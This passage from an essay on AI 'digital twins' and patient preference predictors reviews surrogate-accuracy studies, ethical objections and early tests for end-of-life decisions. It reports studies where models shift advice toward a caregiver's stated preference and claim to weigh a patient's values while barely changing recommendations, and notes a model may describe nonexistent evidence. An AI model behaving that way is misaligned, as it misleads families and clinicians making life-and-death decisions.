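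Treatment choices like this are the best-developed case for letting a simulation decide, because somebody has to choose and nobody can ask Joan.

### How well relatives predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) draws on a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma from which they were unlikely to wake, and the surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help. In several studies, doctors did worse than surrogates. Accuracy may be lower in real decisions, when relatives are grieving and under stress.

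Shalowitz and colleagues then tried a rule that uses only the patient's medical situation. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and not otherwise. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.) The surrogates were relatives who knew the patients personally, yet they were no more accurate than a rule based on what most Americans want. Digital twins also had trouble beating the average answer.

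### From similar patients to the patient's own words

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. Researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, attitudes, experiences and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would learn which characteristics go with which preferences. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists age, gender, education and religion among the likely predictors. A doctor would enter a patient's characteristics and get the probability that the patient would want each treatment.

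If 90% of people like Joan would refuse the feeding tube, this population predictor gives a 90% chance that she would too. Critics object that this is the wrong kind of evidence about an individual because it doesn't reflect her reasons. Another woman with the same background would get the same prediction even if her values were quite different.

Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded with *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). The paper opens with S, a 26-year-old woman who is still in a vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want to be kept alive. Earp and colleagues propose fine-tuning a language model on material such as her writing and earlier treatment decisions, then using it to predict her choice. They call this model a "digital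 psychological twin".

### Does a correct prediction respect the patient?

Suppose such a twin correctly predicts that Joan would refuse the tube. Starke and Jox (2024) argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that following the prediction could still fail to respect her autonomy, since a prediction can be right by chance. They hold that respecting Joan means understanding and applying her reasons, which only another autonomous being can fully do.

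The ethicist Annoni raises a different objection, summarised in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026). Annoni argues that autonomy requires an act of self-determination, such as signing an advance directive (written instructions for future care). A remark in an old email may reveal Joan's attitude, but she wasn't deciding about her treatment when she wrote it.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that knowing what a grandfather wants helps his family respect his autonomy even if they don't know why he wants it. Earp and colleagues also doubt that relatives often understand patients' reasons, given how often they mispredict patients' choices. A model can also offer reasons for people to check. For example, it might cite an email in which a man wrote, after a friend's father had a stroke,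 that he would never want to be kept alive in that state.

The reply about the grandfather is convincing if his family knows what he wants. When they have only a prediction, reasons also matter as evidence. If Joan once said she would refuse a feeding tube because she dreaded burdening her brother, she might accept one if a nursing home could look after her. The man's email would be good evidence too, but a language model can describe an email that doesn't exist, so the family needs to see the original.

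Earp and colleagues also accept the philosopher Schwan's suggestion that the model should predict which treatment fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear would have led her to choose something else. A morbid fear of needles, for instance, shouldn't rule out intravenous medicine once she is unconscious. These deeper values are close to the reflective values discussed earlier, and predictions of them are just as hard to test. The usual test compares predictions with the choices people say they would make, so it would count a correct prediction as wrong whenever someone's stated choice came from fear rather than their deeper values.

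### Values or habits?

A person's emails, posts, purchases and browsing history may reveal more about her habits than her values. People often post a flattering version of their lives, and most of what they write has nothing to do with medicine. Earp and colleagues reply that some people express themselves more freely online than in person. They add that people also adjust what they say to suit their listeners when planning their care, for example by stressing religion or family. They would prefer to supplement or replace social media with interviews, questionnaires and health records.

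Marchegiani thinks better data would make the twin redundant. Suppose Alice is unconscious after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. If she had messaged a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than living paralysed and attached to a machine, her family could read the message themselves. Fine-tuning a model on it would discard its date, its recipient and whether she was joking. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model would fill the gap with general patterns, perhaps in a style that sounds like Alice. Her family would have no reliable way to tell whether the model's answer came from something she wrote or from those general patterns.

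Marchegiani also considers a case where the evidence of a patient's wishes is mixed. Alice's church taught that withdrawing life support from paralysed people was a sin. She repeated this to her family for years, but recently confided her doubts to a friend. A fine-tuned model would probably reproduce the view she had expressed most often. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds passages for and against treatment and shows each one word for word, with its date and source, for the family and doctors to weigh.

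This is a good argument for showing people the evidence, but it leaves out cases where many weak clues support the same conclusion. Joan might never mention feeding tubes in her interview but still describe her father's last months, her dislike of depending on others and her regrets about his care. Participants in the interviews by Park and colleagues likewise implied far more moral attitudes than they stated. A model might combine such clues better than a distressed relative, though this needs testing. The search tool could also show Joan's family private messages, such as ones about an affair. Marchegiani suggests having someone bound by confidentiality read the results first.

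### Who decides, and who answers for a mistake?

Starke and Jox expect that relatives would find it hard to reject a predictor known to be more accurate than they are, so in practice the predictor would decide. They also worry about responsibility. Doctors can often discover later that a program misread a scan, but if Joan dies because a twin wrongly predicted that she would refuse the tube, nobody will ever find out. A program can't take moral responsibility for such a mistake, yet exhausted relatives may be tempted to let it decide anyway.

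Earp and colleagues want hospital policies to keep relatives and clinicians responsible for decisions. Families could decline to use the predictor or reject its prediction, although the default would be to use it if the patient was known to want it. Relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and a disagreement with the predictor might reveal that their own wishes or money worries were influencing them. An anonymous reviewer of the paper warned that families could feel obliged to use even an optional tool. Earp and colleagues agree and propose small trials to measure this pressure.

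Relatives seem open to the idea. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors. The other five said they would decide by the patient's best interests, so they had no use for one. But surrogates generally thought that they should determine how decisions are made, and some worried that hospitals might use predictors to deny expensive care.

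A simple calculation shows how little a slightly better predictor should count for in a dispute. Suppose a predictor is right 70.6% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a relative is right 68% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the predictor is right is

(0.706 × 0.32) / (0.706 × 0.32 + 0.294 × 0.68) = 0.53

This is barely better than a coin toss. When they agree, they are right 84% of the time. In practice, their mistakes probably overlap, since an unusual patient may surprise everyone, so they would be right less often than this when they agree. Still, when they disagree, people should re-examine the evidence rather than defer to the predictor.

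### What researchers have tested

No published trial has compared the predictions of a language model fine-tuned on a patient's own writing with that patient's treatment choices. Earp and colleagues wrote this year that they hadn't yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a page from the Singapore university where several of them work, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early version. That version learns from structured scenarios, and the page doesn't give the number of participants or a baseline. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a member of the team, also has a commercial interest because he owns a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

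The closest thing to a real test is *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025), which Starke and Jox co-wrote. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model was trained on demographic details, one on information likely to be in health records, and one on richer personal information. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6%, the figure used in the calculation. These were conventional statistical models rather than language models, and they predicted the answer to one question from people who could still decide for themselves.

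Earp and colleagues also cite Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations, and suggest that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But that figure is adjusted for how consistently people gave the same answers when retested, while the surrogates' 68% is raw accuracy. The simulations' raw accuracy, 69.4%, is barely higher, and it was measured on questions about social attitudes. Marchegiani adds that the simulations had the whole interview in their prompts, so a model fine-tuned on years of messages might do worse.

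Tests on medical choices are still preliminary. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* gave GPT-4 up to 28 choices by each of 50 synthetic cancer patients, generated from real patients' answers, and had it predict 20 more. The choices traded off survival, health limitations and cost. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues write in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that earlier work suggests language models predict average patient choices with about 70% accuracy, but that it isn't clear whether they can predict how individuals differ.

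A personal predictor might also share its underlying model's tendency to recommend more or less aggressive treatment. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) gave four models a cancer case and a heart case, either without a patient statement or with one of 12, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were on a scale from 1 to 5. Without a stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.

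All four models acknowledged the patient's statement every time, but their ratings shifted by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Where a statement clearly called for more or less aggressive treatment, the share of ratings that moved in the right direction ranged from 62.5% for Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for DeepSeek-R1. A small shift isn't always a mistake, because the best treatment may be the same whatever the patient prefers. Basu describes the study as a pilot, and nobody checked the models' ratings against doctors' judgements. Even so, a model's statement that it has considered Joan's values is weak evidence that those values affected its recommendation.

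Relatives who consult a model may also push it towards their own view. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested models as advisers on 112 eldercare cases. By the fifth turn, the models had changed their advice in 44.7% of cases when a caregiver said they preferred an inferior option, compared with 15.2% when the caregiver was neutral. A patient's own preference had almost the same effect. If Joan's brother argued with her twin, it might end up presenting his opinion as hers.

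### Acting for people who can still speak

Simulations could also act for people who can make their own decisions, as Maya's twin does at work in the example from Bonagiri and colleagues. Someone could go further and let the twin vote for her, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had models vote for Moral Machine users. But even if the twin predicted Maya's vote perfectly, she would lose the chance to hear the arguments and change her mind. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "simulated participation" for consulting models of people instead of the people themselves.

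Under one proposal, people would authorise a twin for specific purposes and could withdraw that permission. Maya's permission to draft emails wouldn't cover signing contracts, and Diego's clinic couldn't pass its model of him to an insurer without new consent and review. People should be able to see what a twin has learned about them, correct or delete that information, and retire an outdated version. Records should show whether a decision came from the person, the twin, or an institution relying on the twin. People should also be able to refuse a twin without losing access to work or medical care.

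These rights are of little use to Joan after her stroke. She would have had to say beforehand which records the twin could use, for which decisions, when it should expire and who could switch it off. Earp and colleagues would prefer patients to consent to the use of each kind of data in advance. Otherwise, a surrogate could consent for them, or the system could use only public material. They also suggest running open models on local computers, so that private messages don't have to leave the hospital. But a surrogate's consent is awkward in a case like S's, because her husband could choose which messages to include and so influence the prediction meant to settle his dispute with her parents.

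### How accurate is accurate enough?

Earp and colleagues originally argued that a personal predictor needed to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Critics reply that this argument leaves out the costs of protecting data, training staff and building each predictor. Biller-Andorno and colleagues add that a predictor used to question surrogates or settle their disputes should clearly outperform the surrogates.

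The required accuracy depends on what happens after a mistake and on who would decide otherwise. As a simplification,

expected harm = (1 − accuracy) × (1 − share of errors caught in time) × harm of an uncaught error

The table uses invented figures, apart from the relative's 68%.

| Decision | Accuracy | Errors caught | Harm of an uncaught error | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya's twin accepts a meeting | 80% | 90% | 1 | 0.02 |
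| Joan's twin decides about life support | 80% | 0% | 100 | 20 |
| Joan's brother decides about life support | 68% | 0% | 100 | 32 |

To reduce the expected harm to 0.02, Joan's twin would have to be right 99.98% of the time. Her brother couldn't be that accurate either, and someone has to decide, so it is fairer to compare the twin with him. On these figures the twin would be the better choice, unless its other drawbacks outweighed the difference. But if a general rule about what most people want were right 79% of the time, a twin that had read Joan's private messages would be only slightly more accurate. For a patient without relatives, the alternative may be a doctor who has never spoken to her, so even a less accurate twin could help, though nobody who knew her would be there to notice if it was wrong.

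In Maya's case, people can usually ask her instead of relying on her twin. A twin that is right 80% of the time may be good enough for meetings she can cancel, but letting it sign a contract she can't get out of would be reckless when she could read the contract herself.

The two possible mistakes about Joan may not be equally bad, either. Let D be the harm of letting her die when she wanted to live, and T the harm of keeping her alive when she wanted to die. Withdrawing treatment does less expected harm only if

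probability that she would refuse treatment > D / (D + T)

If D is four times T, the threshold is 80%, so a 70% chance that she would refuse favours continuing treatment, even though refusal is more likely. The twin therefore has to give a probability, not just a verdict, and its probabilities have to be reliable, meaning that about 80% of patients with a prediction of 80% really would refuse. Because death is irreversible, continuing treatment also lets doctors stop a feeding tube later if new evidence turns up.

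Joan is the best person to say how the two mistakes compare, and she could do so while she is well. Ballantyne and Style, two of the commentators on the original proposal, suggest using a personal predictor to draft an advance directive, which the person then corrects and approves. This would largely meet Annoni's objection, because Joan would make the decision herself. Earp and colleagues like the idea, partly because decades of campaigning have not persuaded most people to write directives unaided. If Joan answered some of the questions before seeing the draft, she would be less likely to approve an answer just because it was already filled in. Researchers could also compare the twin's predictions with her own choices.
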